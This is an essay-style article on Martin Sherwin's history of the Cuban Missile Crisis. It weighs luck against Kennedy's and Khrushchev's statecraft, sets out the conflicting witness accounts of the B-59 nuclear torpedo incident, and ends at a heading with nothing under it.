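# Martin Sherwin's Gambling with Armageddon: luck in the Cuban Missile Crisis and the argument about AI risk

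## What does Gambling with Armageddon argue?

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. It lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962, and historians commonly rank it as the most dangerous moment of the Cold War. *Gambling with Armageddon*, by the American historian Martin J. Sherwin (2020), recounts the crisis and the preceding seventeen years of nuclear policy. Sherwin argued that President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid a war, but that this would not have been enough without luck. Some people who write about the dangers of advanced AI now use the crisis to give a similar warning.

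### The crisis and its settlement

On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th and gathered a group of advisers, the ExComm, who at first mainly discussed bombing the sites, with or without an invasion afterward. He settled on a naval blockade. In a television speech on 22 October he called it a "quarantine" and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, an essay by Sherwin from shortly before the fiftieth anniversary, puts the American force at nearly 200 ships, on an arc 500 miles north of Havana.

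Kennedy and Khrushchev argued by letter. On 24 October Khrushchev called the blockade "outright banditry". Within days he was writing that both men were tightening a knot of war that neither might be able to untie. On 27 October, which historians call Black Saturday, he also publicly demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. The same day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, urged Kennedy to bomb the launch site.

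The settlement came the next morning, and part of it was secret. Khrushchev agreed, in a letter that Washington Monthly quotes, to "dismantle the arms, which you describe as offensive, and crate and return them", and Kennedy publicly pledged not to invade Cuba. The evening before, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the US would remove its missiles from Turkey once the crisis was over. President Kennedy's former advisers confirmed this long afterwards in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, though they denied that it was a "deal". Sherwin calls it a quid pro quo, as does The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022).

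Because the trade was kept secret, Americans remembered the crisis as if Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had given way. Commentary's *The Missiles of October* describes this picture of an American triumph. It notes that Kennedy's staff drew general lessons from it about how to manage a crisis, and Sherwin wrote against those lessons.

### Sherwin and the bomb

During the crisis, in October 1962, Sherwin was a junior intelligence officer in a Navy anti-submarine squadron near San Diego and had custody of its secret war plans. Hours before Kennedy's speech, he was ordered to take the plans out of the safe and deliver them to the senior staff. If war came, the squadron was to move to Baja California in Mexico, out of the missiles' range, and the younger officers joked about how delightful it would be to die on the beaches there.

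He then became one of the first historians to study nuclear weapons as a subject of their own. His former student James Hershberg describes his career in an obituary in Passport (2022), the newsletter of the American diplomatic historians' society. Sherwin's doctoral thesis grew into *A World Destroyed* (1975), on the decision to use the atomic bomb. With Kai Bird he wrote *American Prometheus* (2005), a Pulitzer Prize-winning biography of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. He taught at Princeton, Tufts and George Mason, and in the 1980s he ran joint classes by video link between students in Massachusetts and Moscow. He also campaigned openly against the arms race. He had hoped to finish his book on the crisis for its 50th anniversary in 2012, but it took him eight more years. He died in October 2021, a year after it came out.

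### Why Khrushchev chose missiles

Only the second of the book's two parts deals with October 1962. Because reviewers wrote mostly about that part, Sherwin (2021) used *Nothing Was Inevitable* to restate what he called the book's overarching argument. He wrote that the crisis came out of the irresponsible way first the United States and then the Soviet Union had valued and used nuclear weapons since 1945.

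Khrushchev and Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, expected an American invasion. The CIA had already tried one using Cuban exiles, which failed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. The fear of another invasion explains why Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, but not why he chose missiles that could reach American cities. He could have brought Cuba into the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. He could also have stationed enough Soviet troops on the island that any invader would have had to fight them, or openly announced short-range nuclear weapons for its defence.

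Sherwin's explanation begins with Hiroshima, where the United States presented the bomb to the world as a legitimate weapon. In 1950 President Truman went ahead with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb over the objections of his government's scientific advisers, "if only for bargaining purposes with the Russians". Sherwin considers this reason fateful. A limited number of weapons is arguably enough to deter an attack, but more weapons can always be useful for bargaining. Under President Eisenhower, a secret paper of October 1953, NSC 162/2, made it formal policy to consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and his government threatened "massive retaliation" against Soviet aggression. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 weapons to more than 22,000 in his eight years in office. His government also arranged to put nuclear missiles in Turkey, about 130 miles from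 Soviet territory.

Khrushchev did not want to fight a nuclear war. He recalled that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons he could not sleep for several days, until he decided that nobody could ever use them. But he could still threaten to use them, as the Americans did with apparent success. History News Network's *Martin Sherwin's "Gambling with Armageddon" Strips away the Myths of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes Sherwin as saying that massive retaliation gave Khrushchev a "blueprint". Missiles in Cuba would protect Castro and create what Khrushchev called a balance of fear. They would also give him leverage over West Berlin, the Western-held half of a city deep inside communist East Germany. If he installed them in secret and the Americans found them only when they were ready to fire, Washington would hesitate to attack.

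Sherwin (2020) overstates this argument in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay for the book's publication, where he wrote that the role of nuclear weapons in the Cold War had "dictated" Khrushchev's choice. Sherwin himself lists alternatives, and Anastas Mikoyan, the colleague Khrushchev trusted most, warned that the plan risked provoking an attack on Cuba and "losing everything". American policy made the gamble look reasonable to Khrushchev but did not force him to take it.

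Archival evidence also can't settle Sherwin's favourite counterfactual. He asks whether the next seventeen years would have gone differently if Truman had declined to drop the atomic bomb on Japan and his secretary of war had then told Congress that no civilised society would use such a weapon. Sherwin plainly thinks so, but he leaves it as a question.

### Stevenson and the hawks

Reviewers noticed two of the book's revisions. One concerns Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations. He had lost two presidential elections to Eisenhower, and both Kennedy brothers disliked him. While the other advisers were choosing between an air strike alone and an air strike with an invasion, Stevenson urged Kennedy to negotiate. In a memo at the start of the crisis, he told the president to make clear, before taking any action, that "the existence of nuclear missile bases anywhere is negotiable".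 Suri (2021), in *The Nuclear Military-Industrial Complex*, calls him the unlikely hero of the book.

The eventual bargain, which traded missile bases, looks a lot like Stevenson's advice, but it is harder to show that it came from him, since Kennedy never gave him the credit. Kirkus Reviews observed that Sherwin credits Stevenson more than most scholars do, though Sherwin also names a second influence, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Andrew Bacevich, reviewing the book in Commonweal, describes White House leaks that afterwards cast Stevenson as an appeaser. Kornbluh's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) blames the president for this treatment.

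Sherwin also argues that most of the ExComm wanted to bomb and invade Cuba. In the familiar story, its members' wise counsel steered Kennedy to safety, but "nothing", Sherwin writes, "could be further from the truth". Kennedy had secretly recorded the meetings, and when the tapes became public in the 1990s, historians could check the participants' memoirs against them. Robert Kennedy had presented himself as a peacemaker in his posthumous *Thirteen Days*, but on the tapes he sometimes sides with the hawks. The members also knew much less than they thought about the Soviet forces already in Cuba, which included about 42,000 troops and 164 nuclear warheads, some of them for battlefield use against a landing.

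Sherwin says that if the ExComm had had its way, "there would have been a war". That doesn't fit every member. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, developed the blockade option on the second day and told the group that the missiles were a political problem, not a military one. But Sherwin also finds support for force outside the ExComm. He was most disturbed to learn of Kennedy's meeting with congressional leaders on 22 October, where Senator Richard Russell called for an invasion because he thought a war was "coming someday" anyway. Several of the book's reviewers wanted Congress to have a say over the use of nuclear weapons. Sherwin shared their worry, but answered that in 1962 this would have made war more likely.

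### What Sherwin says about luck

In Sherwin's argument, luck means that the outcome depended on events the leaders neither controlled nor knew about. His main example is the Soviet submarine B-59. On Black Saturday, its captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, prevented the launch. Arkhipov's good sense was not luck, but his presence on that submarine was, and peace depended on a decision that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew anyone was making.

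One broad explanation for the peace is luck, meaning that it would probably have failed without chance events of this kind, whatever the leaders wanted. Another is statecraft, which attributes the peace mainly to the choices of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Sherwin favors luck, but his wording is inconsistent.

In the essay before the anniversary, Sherwin wrote that the leaders' shared aversion to war was "essential, but the indispensable ingredient was luck". Since "essential" and "indispensable" mean nearly the same thing, the sentence, taken strictly, makes the aversion to war and luck both necessary and neither sufficient. The end of the essay is less balanced, attributing the escape from global nuclear war to the "random selection process" that put Arkhipov on B-59.

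Sherwin's October 2020 essay reverses the order, giving other reasons before luck. He begins by saying that the crisis ended peacefully because neither leader wanted a war, because Castro frightened Khrushchev into thinking that an American attack was imminent, because Stevenson persuaded Kennedy that diplomacy could work, and because Kennedy rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice. He then adds that "despite all of the above, it ended peacefully because of luck". He concludes that people are alive today because Kennedy and Khrushchev understood that firing the weapons would be "the final failure".

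The two essays differ in emphasis, but Sherwin had not softened his view about luck. The book came out in the same month as the second essay, and on its fifth page, in a passage Suri quotes, Sherwin writes that crisis management "was in the mix, but the indispensable ingredient was luck". He also gives considerable weight to the leaders' choices. Griffin (2021), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revealed*, points to the passage in which Sherwin says the book's "ultimate subject" is how Kennedy came to change his mind and resist a military strike.

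Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, advised Kennedy during the crisis, and in 1969 he reviewed *Thirteen Days* under the subtitle "Homage to Plain Dumb Luck". According to *"Plain Dumb Luck" and the War Power* (Tyler, 2021), Sherwin says he was sceptical of Acheson's verdict at first but came to agree with it.

Sherwin adopted Acheson's phrase more than his reasoning. Acheson had been the strongest voice for an immediate air strike. The Spectator (1962) reported that December that he had admitted a misjudgement and said Kennedy was right. But by 1969 he again held that a strike had been the only effective course, and that remarkable luck had let Kennedy get the missiles out without one. In 1971 the newspaper report *Kennedy was out of his depth* quoted him as saying that the president "was not decisive". So by luck Acheson meant that a weak policy had happened to work. He died that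 year, decades before English-language historians learned what had happened on B-59. Acheson was complaining that Kennedy had used too little force, while Sherwin used the role of luck to argue against nuclear weapons themselves.

McNamara came closer to Sherwin's meaning when he said in a late reflection, "At the end we lucked out" (reprinted in RealClearPublicAffairs' *Great American Stories*, 2022). He meant that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational and still came that close to nuclear war.

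Near the end of the book, Sherwin writes that the "real lesson" of the crisis is that "nuclear armaments create the perils they are deployed to prevent" and do little to resolve them. In his 2021 reply he went further and called deterrence theory a fraud, arguing that governments had used the weapons mainly to coerce one another. He wanted a world without nuclear weapons because anything less "leaves our species dependent on good luck or dumb luck".

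### Reception

The press liked the book. In *Coming Close to Nuclear Holocaust*, his New York Times review, Talmage Boston (2020) said it should become the definitive account of its subject. He saw Kennedy as its real hero and put luck last among its three themes. Marc Ambinder, in The American Scholar's *Saved By Accident*, complained of digressions and found most of the material familiar. He also took Sherwin to be arguing that the peace was simply dumb luck, not the result of adroit diplomacy or cooler heads, whereas Sherwin argues that the leaders' restraint was also essential.

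Sherwin's mention of luck was not very controversial among historians. The review essay *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how the literature gradually moved from admiring accounts by Kennedy's circle to a view of the crisis as a dangerous draw that also required good luck. Sherwin made luck the main explanation, whereas earlier accounts had treated it as a minor one.

The academic response was also favorable, though some of it came from friends. The law blog Balkinization held a symposium on the book in spring 2021, and one participant, Sanford Levinson, had already written a warm endorsement for the publisher. Suri's contribution was the most searching. He admired the book but found its account of the non-American actors less thorough than its account of Washington. This matters because the argument rests heavily on what Khrushchev thought and what happened inside a Soviet submarine.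 Suri also asked whether Russia and China would become more or less accommodating if the United States gave up its reliance on nuclear weapons. Sherwin's reply discusses Congress and Khrushchev's motives at length but does not address that question.

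## How close did B-59 and other incidents come to starting a nuclear war?

Sherwin's case for luck relies mainly on one evening aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. American crews logged only what they could observe from outside the submarine. Historians rely on the memories of a few Soviet officers for what happened inside, and those accounts conflict and became public more than thirty years later.

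### 27 October aboard B-59

B-59 and three sister submarines left the Soviet Arctic on 1 October for Mariel, a Cuban port where the Soviet navy planned a base. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans hunting them did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. A submerged diesel submarine runs on batteries and has to come up to recharge them, so pursuers can force it to the surface by keeping it down until the batteries run low. The US Navy called this "hunt to exhaustion", according to Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

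Kennedy's government tried to make the hunt for Soviet submarines safe. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how McNamara told the Navy on 23 October to signal submarines to surface, using practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow, but the Soviet captains said in interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that has collected most of the evidence on the submarines. Peace News, however, reports that the message reached B-59 before it dived on 25 October. Even a crew that knew the procedure would have struggled to tell a practice charge from a real one. John Peterson, who served on one of the American destroyers, acknowledged in 2002 that the explosions might have sounded very different from below.

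By 27 October B-59's batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lights worked. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C in the engine room. The carbon dioxide was near a deadly level, and men on duty fainted one after another. The crew counted fourteen ships closing in. Captain Valentin Savitsky could not reach the naval staff in Moscow and had no way of finding out whether a war had begun.

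### Who saw what

The famous version is Orlov's, which he gave to a Russian journalist, Alexander Mozgovoi, who published it in a newspaper in 1995 and in a book in 2002. In the book's text, translated as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the submarine is still submerged when an explosion stronger than the others shakes it. Savitsky, exhausted and furious, summons the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and orders him to prepare it. "We will die, but we will sink them all," he shouts. Then he controls his temper, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decides to surface.

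Ryurik Ketov said the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. In his account, summarised by the National Security Archive (2022) from a 2012 interview, American aircraft and ships harassed the submarine so aggressively that Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

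Sherwin calls Ketov's the most complete account. But Ketov commanded B-4, a different submarine, and was not there.

Two others on board, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, left recollections that the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. As Peace News summarises them, Savitsky gave the order twice. He first gave it under water, as Orlov said, and then took it back. He gave it again after surfacing, when a Navy patrol plane flew over with its searchlight on and fired tracer bullets close to the hull. This time he did reach the control room, and he had the torpedo prepared for a tube aimed at the destroyer USS Cony. The signals officer behind him was the one who got stuck in the tower, with his searchlight, so Arkhipov, still on the bridge, could read a message flashing from the Cony, whose captain was apologising for the plane. Arkhipov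 shouted down to stop the preparations.

Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about that night only once, at a conference in Moscow in 1997, the year before he died. He described at least a dozen low passes by aircraft, more than 300 cannon shells, and destroyers cutting across the bow. He said the searchlights had blinded the captain, Savitsky, so badly that he "physically could not give any orders", and that once Savitsky could see again, it was clear the planes were firing past the boat. He never said that Savitsky gave an order. He suggested, only as a hypothesis, that Savitsky could have dived on instinct, and that nobody below would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them. "That is war," he added. He did not mention his own part, and the word "nuclear" came up only in the headline of Mozgovoi's article, which he called vile.

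| Witness | Where he was | The order | What prevented a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard, below | Once, submerged | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Once, on the surface | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |
| Leonenko | Aboard, below | Twice, submerged and on the surface | A change of mind, then Arkhipov reading the American signal |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | None mentioned | The captain saw that the planes were firing past |

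The only man in the table who stood beside Savitsky on the tower is also the one who reported no order. He had reasons to keep quiet. He thought the story was part of a plot to defame the Soviet navy, and the National Security Archive says the submarine commanders tried for almost forty years to suppress it. The Archive reads his talk as implicit confirmation of the story. That goes somewhat too far, because he confirmed the harassment and the confusion on the tower but not the order.

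Sherwin wrote that all the versions make the same basic point, that without Arkhipov the torpedo would have been fired, but Orlov's version does not. In his printed account, Savitsky restrains himself, then consults Arkhipov and another officer about surfacing.

### The three-man vote

In the popular story, which is even more dramatic, a captain could fire only if all three senior officers on board agreed. Savitsky and Maslennikov wanted to fire, but Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You and almost everyone you know owe your life to this man* (2016) calls this the usual version but warns that the details are controversial.

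The story of a vote among three officers goes back at least to *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a press report from the October 2002 Havana conference that made B-59 famous. According to the report, Orlov said that three officers had to approve and that two wanted to shoot. But his own printed recollections from the same year contain no vote or requirement that three officers agree, and they do not give Maslennikov's opinion. Ketov's account has no vote either. Arkhipov quoted the captain's written instructions, which allowed the use of conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack. He did not mention anyone's consent.

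The National Security Archive reports that the captains also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. Those instructions would have given them pre-delegated authority, or advance permission to fire without a new order from Moscow. But when Nikolai Shumkov, captain of B-130, another of the four submarines, ordered his torpedoes prepared, the officer guarding the nuclear one told him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. So it isn't clear what the rules were, or that they included a vote.

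### Is the story true?

Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, doubts the B-59 story. He told Meduza, in *Closer now than ever* (2024), that the evidence for the incident is "all oral history" and not particularly convincing. When the Russian Defence Ministry declassified papers on the crisis in 2022, he hoped to find something about Arkhipov but didn't, though he concedes that this proves nothing. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he calls the story "contradictory oral history" and agrees with an unnamed historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions causing a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

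That historian is probably Theodore Voorhees, though Radchenko's essay does not confirm it. Voorhees is a lawyer; the University of Michigan Press notice for his book *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* lists him as senior counsel at a law firm. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compared nine published accounts of the confrontation and found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody on either side deserves the title "the man who saved the world", and that good luck does not explain the peaceful ending.

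The contradictions between witnesses damage the hero story, but they do much less to show that B-59 was safe. The witnesses disagree about whether the captain lost control of himself under water or on the surface, but they may still be right that he lost control. Three men who were on board described an order to ready the torpedo, and Ketov, who knew Savitsky and served in the same brigade, came to believe them. But Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not think Savitsky would have given such an order, and Ketov was one of those commanders.

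But these witnesses are not independent. Orlov's story was already famous when Leonenko's and Mikhailov's recollections became widely known, and old shipmates talk to one another. Documents from the time don't help much. The American deck logs establish that B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October, but they can't show what its captain shouted. The Soviet commanders' own draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably worked on, doesn't mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive interprets the omission as a sign of concealment. That may be right, but the report would look the same if nothing much had happened. The Russian records of Operation Kama, the navy's name for the submarines' mission, are still classified and could resolve much of the uncertainty.

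On present evidence, Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once, but we don't know how close his crew came to firing it. The order doesn't necessarily mean he intended to fire. Shumkov too ordered the tube prepared, but according to Burr and Blanton he did it to impress his political officer. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing, "because we would go up with it if we did".

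### Was Arkhipov there by chance?

Sherwin put Arkhipov's presence on B-59 down to chance, and Ketov said he "happened to be on board", but neither description fits very well. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the brigade, and B-59 was its flagship. Orlov, complaining about how crowded the boats were, mentions that officers of the brigade headquarters were also aboard. The navy had put senior staff on the boats on purpose, and one would expect some of them to be on the flagship.

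This matters because an arrangement is more likely than a coincidence to work again. If the Soviet navy routinely placed a second senior officer beside a captain, or a security officer beside a nuclear torpedo, some of the safety in October 1962 was built in, even though Kennedy didn't know about it. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, counts submarine captains and base commanders among those who stopped dangerous escalations when organisations or machines malfunctioned.

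Organisation doesn't explain everything, though. Nobody planned the blocked stairway, if there was one, or arranged for Arkhipov to be standing where he could read the Cony's light. The navy's staffing rules also didn't guarantee that the chief of staff would stay calm after weeks in that heat. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits "sheer luck", which fairly describes the encounter on the surface as Leonenko told it. It is a less accurate description of Orlov's version, in which the captain calms down and takes advice from the officers the navy had assigned him.

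### From an order to a war

Even a captain who meant to fire was several steps away from a general nuclear war. The risk is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the step before it has happened:

P(war) = P(order) × P(firing, given the order) × P(US nuclear reply, given the firing) × P(general war, given the reply)

Nobody knows these numbers, and Radchenko objects that one can't put a number on something that did not happen. The figures here are illustrative. If each step has a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A sceptic might allow a 10% chance that a captain in Savitsky's position gives the order in earnest, 50% that his crew fires, 30% that the United States answers with nuclear weapons and 30% that general war follows. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.5%.

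The experts are most confident about the third step, perhaps too confident. Sherwin thought that sinking American ships with a nuclear torpedo was guaranteed to bring a nuclear response. Burr and Blanton also expected one, and point out that American carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges on board. McNamara was a little more cautious, saying at Havana that such an attack could easily have escalated into a full exchange. But a nuclear attack on the submarines would have been a smaller step than an attack on Soviet cities, and Kennedy would have had some reason to stop there. If the third step is certain and the sceptic's other numbers stay the same, the risk rises from about 0.5% to 1.5%.

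The US Navy forced three of the four submarines to the surface. If each had carried the same independent risk, the combined risk would be about 1.3% using the sceptic's numbers and 18% using the even odds. These figures are probably too high, because B-59's crew had a worse time than the others and the other two submarines surfaced after the settlement. But the figures also leave out accidents. Orlov thought the main danger was an accident caused by exhausted men handling failing machinery, and Joseph Bouchard, who wrote a major study of naval operations in the crisis, agreed.

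Even a half-percent risk of losing a large part of humanity is appalling, but it is far from Sherwin's claim that the peace would *probably* have failed without luck. For B-59 alone to make a war more likely than not, each of the four steps would have needed a probability of about 84%, and the evidence doesn't support numbers that high. Sherwin's case therefore also depends on other incidents.

### The two U-2s

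Two of them happened in the air on the same day, and both are much better documented. In the first, Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 to collect air samples near the North Pole for routine monitoring of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights prevented him from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over the Chukotka peninsula, in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him. American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him, and because of the alert they carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, as Michael Dobbs recounts in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008). The two groups of fighters never met, and Maultsby, who had run out of fuel, glided back and landed safely.

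The flight into Soviet airspace fits the definition of luck better than B-59 does. Neither leader ordered it or knew of it until it was under way, and no safeguard aboard the plane corrected the mistake. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber. They didn't, and a single aircraft would have been an unusual way to begin an attack.

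Soviet air defence officers shot down the other U-2, flown by Major Rudolf Anderson, over Cuba without authorisation from Moscow. Sherwin writes that Castro had badgered the Soviet commander into it, and that neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew the order was local. They could reasonably have taken it for a deliberate escalation by Khrushchev. Earlier that week they had agreed in principle to bomb the responsible missile site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose to wait.

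Anderson's death is the clearest case of the leaders losing control, because a subordinate actually fired. It is also evidence that escalation isn't automatic. The shot was bad luck, but Kennedy contained it by deciding not to retaliate immediately. Still, B-59 surfaced only hours later. If Savitsky had sunk a destroyer that evening, Kennedy would have faced a second and far worse attack on the same day, so his patience over the U-2 is only a rough guide to what he would have done.

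### The Okinawa missiles

Sherwin also uses a story from Okinawa, then under American control, where the US Air Force kept nuclear cruise missiles. The story comes from John Bordne, a former missile crewman, and Aaron Tovish's *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015) made it widely known. Bordne said that in the early hours of 28 October, local time, his crew received a coded order to launch its four missiles, and the codes checked out. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on the shift, was suspicious because American forces were not yet at the highest state of alert, as they should have been for a launch, and most of the targets were not in the Soviet Union. He stalled, sent armed men to stop another launch officer from going ahead, and telephoned for confirmation until the order to stand down arrived.

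If it happened, this was a worse near miss than B-59, because the order to fire had come from above and applied to weapons far more powerful than a torpedo. But within months, other veterans of the Okinawa missile units publicly disputed the story. They told Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, that no such order had come and that Bordne's details did not match the procedures they had followed. Bassett had died in 2011 and could not confirm or deny the story, and no official record of the order has come to light. The story may be based on a real event, perhaps a drill or a garbled message. Until a document confirms it, it is weaker evidence than B-59, where several men who were on board at least agree that their captain called for the torpedo.

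## Did Kennedy and Khrushchev prevent the war, or were they lucky?

Within weeks, Kennedy's circle credited the president with the peaceful ending, decades before Americans learned about the nuclear torpedo on B-59. Historians have since rejected much of this story, but they have also built a better case that Kennedy and Khrushchev prevented war, partly from the same archives that revealed the accidents.

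### The insiders' histories

The first version appeared that December in the Saturday Evening Post (1962), which opened it with a remark by Dean Rusk, the secretary of state: "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." Kornbluh notes that the article portrayed Kennedy as a leader who "never lost his nerve".

Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, and a White House aide, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then wrote long biographies of him. Schlesinger wrote that the crisis showed an American leadership "unsurpassed in the responsible management of power". Walton (1972) quoted the line in *Cold War and Counterrevolution*, a critical history of Kennedy's foreign policy.

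*Thirteen Days* presents Robert Kennedy as the leader of the doves, which the New York Review of Books expected to surprise many readers. The note printed with the newspaper serial of Kennedy's manuscript mentioned only "small corrections" by Sorensen. But in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, his 2023 survey of the scholarship, William Morgan says that Kennedy drafted the book to help his presidential campaign and that Sorensen edited it heavily.

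A more serious defect in these accounts was that the few advisers who knew about the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey hid it, and McNamara and Rusk were among those who denied it for years.

### What the tapes and Soviet records changed

Transcripts of the meetings that Kennedy secretly taped came out between the 1980s and 2004. On 16 October, the first day of the crisis, he agreed with the advisers who wanted to bomb. He also knew that he had helped to limit his own options the month before, when he publicly warned the Soviets that he would not accept the missiles. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes him saying that day, "I should have said we don't care". After that warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risk.

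The ExComm's debates were also less orderly than the memoirs suggested. The sociologist David Gibson, whose work Morgan describes, studied how the members talked, including who interrupted whom. He found that the group agreed on a blockade, which nobody could show would get the missiles out by itself, partly because they stopped discussing certain risks. For example, the blockade might fail, and the United States might then have to bomb missiles that had become ready to fire in the meantime.

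But the tapes improved Kennedy's reputation in one important respect. They show that on 27 October, when most of the ExComm wanted to ignore Khrushchev's demand about Turkey, Kennedy kept coming back to it. By the end, in Morgan's words, he was "the leading peacenik in the room".

Soviet sources also changed historians' view of Khrushchev. He had sent Washington a rambling letter that asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, and the next morning he sent a stiffer one that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The CIA thought his colleagues were pressing him to defy Washington, according to James Lindsay's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity* (2026). Historians now agree that Khrushchev wrote both letters himself. After sending the first, he read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that proposed trading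 the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and he decided he could get more. So Kennedy was bargaining with a man who controlled Soviet policy, although he did not control every Soviet officer.

### The better case for the leaders

Kennedy's choice of the quarantine looks better now than it did in 1962. On 21 October the general in charge of the air strike told him that even a large attack would destroy only 90 to 95% of the missiles. The Soviets had sent 36 medium-range missiles, with a one-megaton warhead for each, so two to four would have survived such an attack. The quarantine killed nobody, gave Khrushchev time to think and left the other options open.

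Kennedy took similar care over details. Lindsay writes that on Black Saturday Kennedy learned that a Soviet ship was a hundred miles from the quarantine line and heading for it, and that nobody had told Moscow exactly where the line was. He had the line's position sent to Moscow through the United Nations. He also chose not to retaliate when the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, and that evening he offered to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

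Historians disagree about how much this last offer achieved. Freedman, in *Countdown to Armageddon*, argues that a secret and informal promise had no political value to Khrushchev. He gives more weight to the pledge not to invade and to Robert Kennedy's warning that the American military was pressing the president to act. Morgan treats the promise as part of what Khrushchev accepted. Either way, it shows how far the president would go to avoid a war, and he was ready to go further. Sheldon Stern, a historian who has listened to hundreds of hours of the tapes, describes a fallback plan in his 2020 review, *Reviewing a New History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If Khrushchev refused, the United Nations would publicly propose the missile trade as if the idea were its own, and the president would accept the political damage.

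Khrushchev also showed restraint once the Americans had discovered the missiles. He kept the warheads miles from the missiles to prevent an unauthorised launch. According to Radchenko's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, on 22 October the Kremlin forbade its forces in Cuba to use any nuclear weapon, and it repeated the ban over the following days. Radchenko finds no sign in the surviving Soviet records that Khrushchev ever meant to authorise a strike on the United States.

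Castro was convinced that an invasion was coming, so he went to the Soviet embassy and dictated a letter to Khrushchev. If the Americans invaded, he wrote, the Soviet Union should eliminate the danger forever in an act of "legitimate" self-defence, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be". The ambassador asked whether he meant that the Soviets should launch first. Castro didn't want to put it so directly, but Khrushchev took it that way and was horrified. He said that only someone blinded by revolutionary passion, or with no idea what nuclear war meant, could talk like that.

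Khrushchev later said that the ambassador's telegram had helped force him to accept Kennedy's terms. Only the first warning, which reached Moscow on the afternoon of the 27th, came early enough to have done that. The full letter arrived at one o'clock the next afternoon, after the Soviet leadership had accepted the deal that morning. Khrushchev had also made both his offers before he heard from Castro, so the warning probably hurried him towards a settlement he already wanted.

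Radchenko attributes both men's caution to their experience of war. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War and Kennedy had served in it. Not long before the crisis, Kennedy had also read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the miscalculations that started the First World War. Thomas Powers, in the London Review of Books article *And after we've struck Cuba*, instead credits the lessons of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. He thinks they taught Kennedy to say what he wanted, ignore bluster and keep up the pressure. Neither explanation is very satisfying, because the Joint Chiefs had been through the same war and drew the opposite conclusion from Munich. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that the blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich.

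### Could Soviet officers in Cuba fire on their own?

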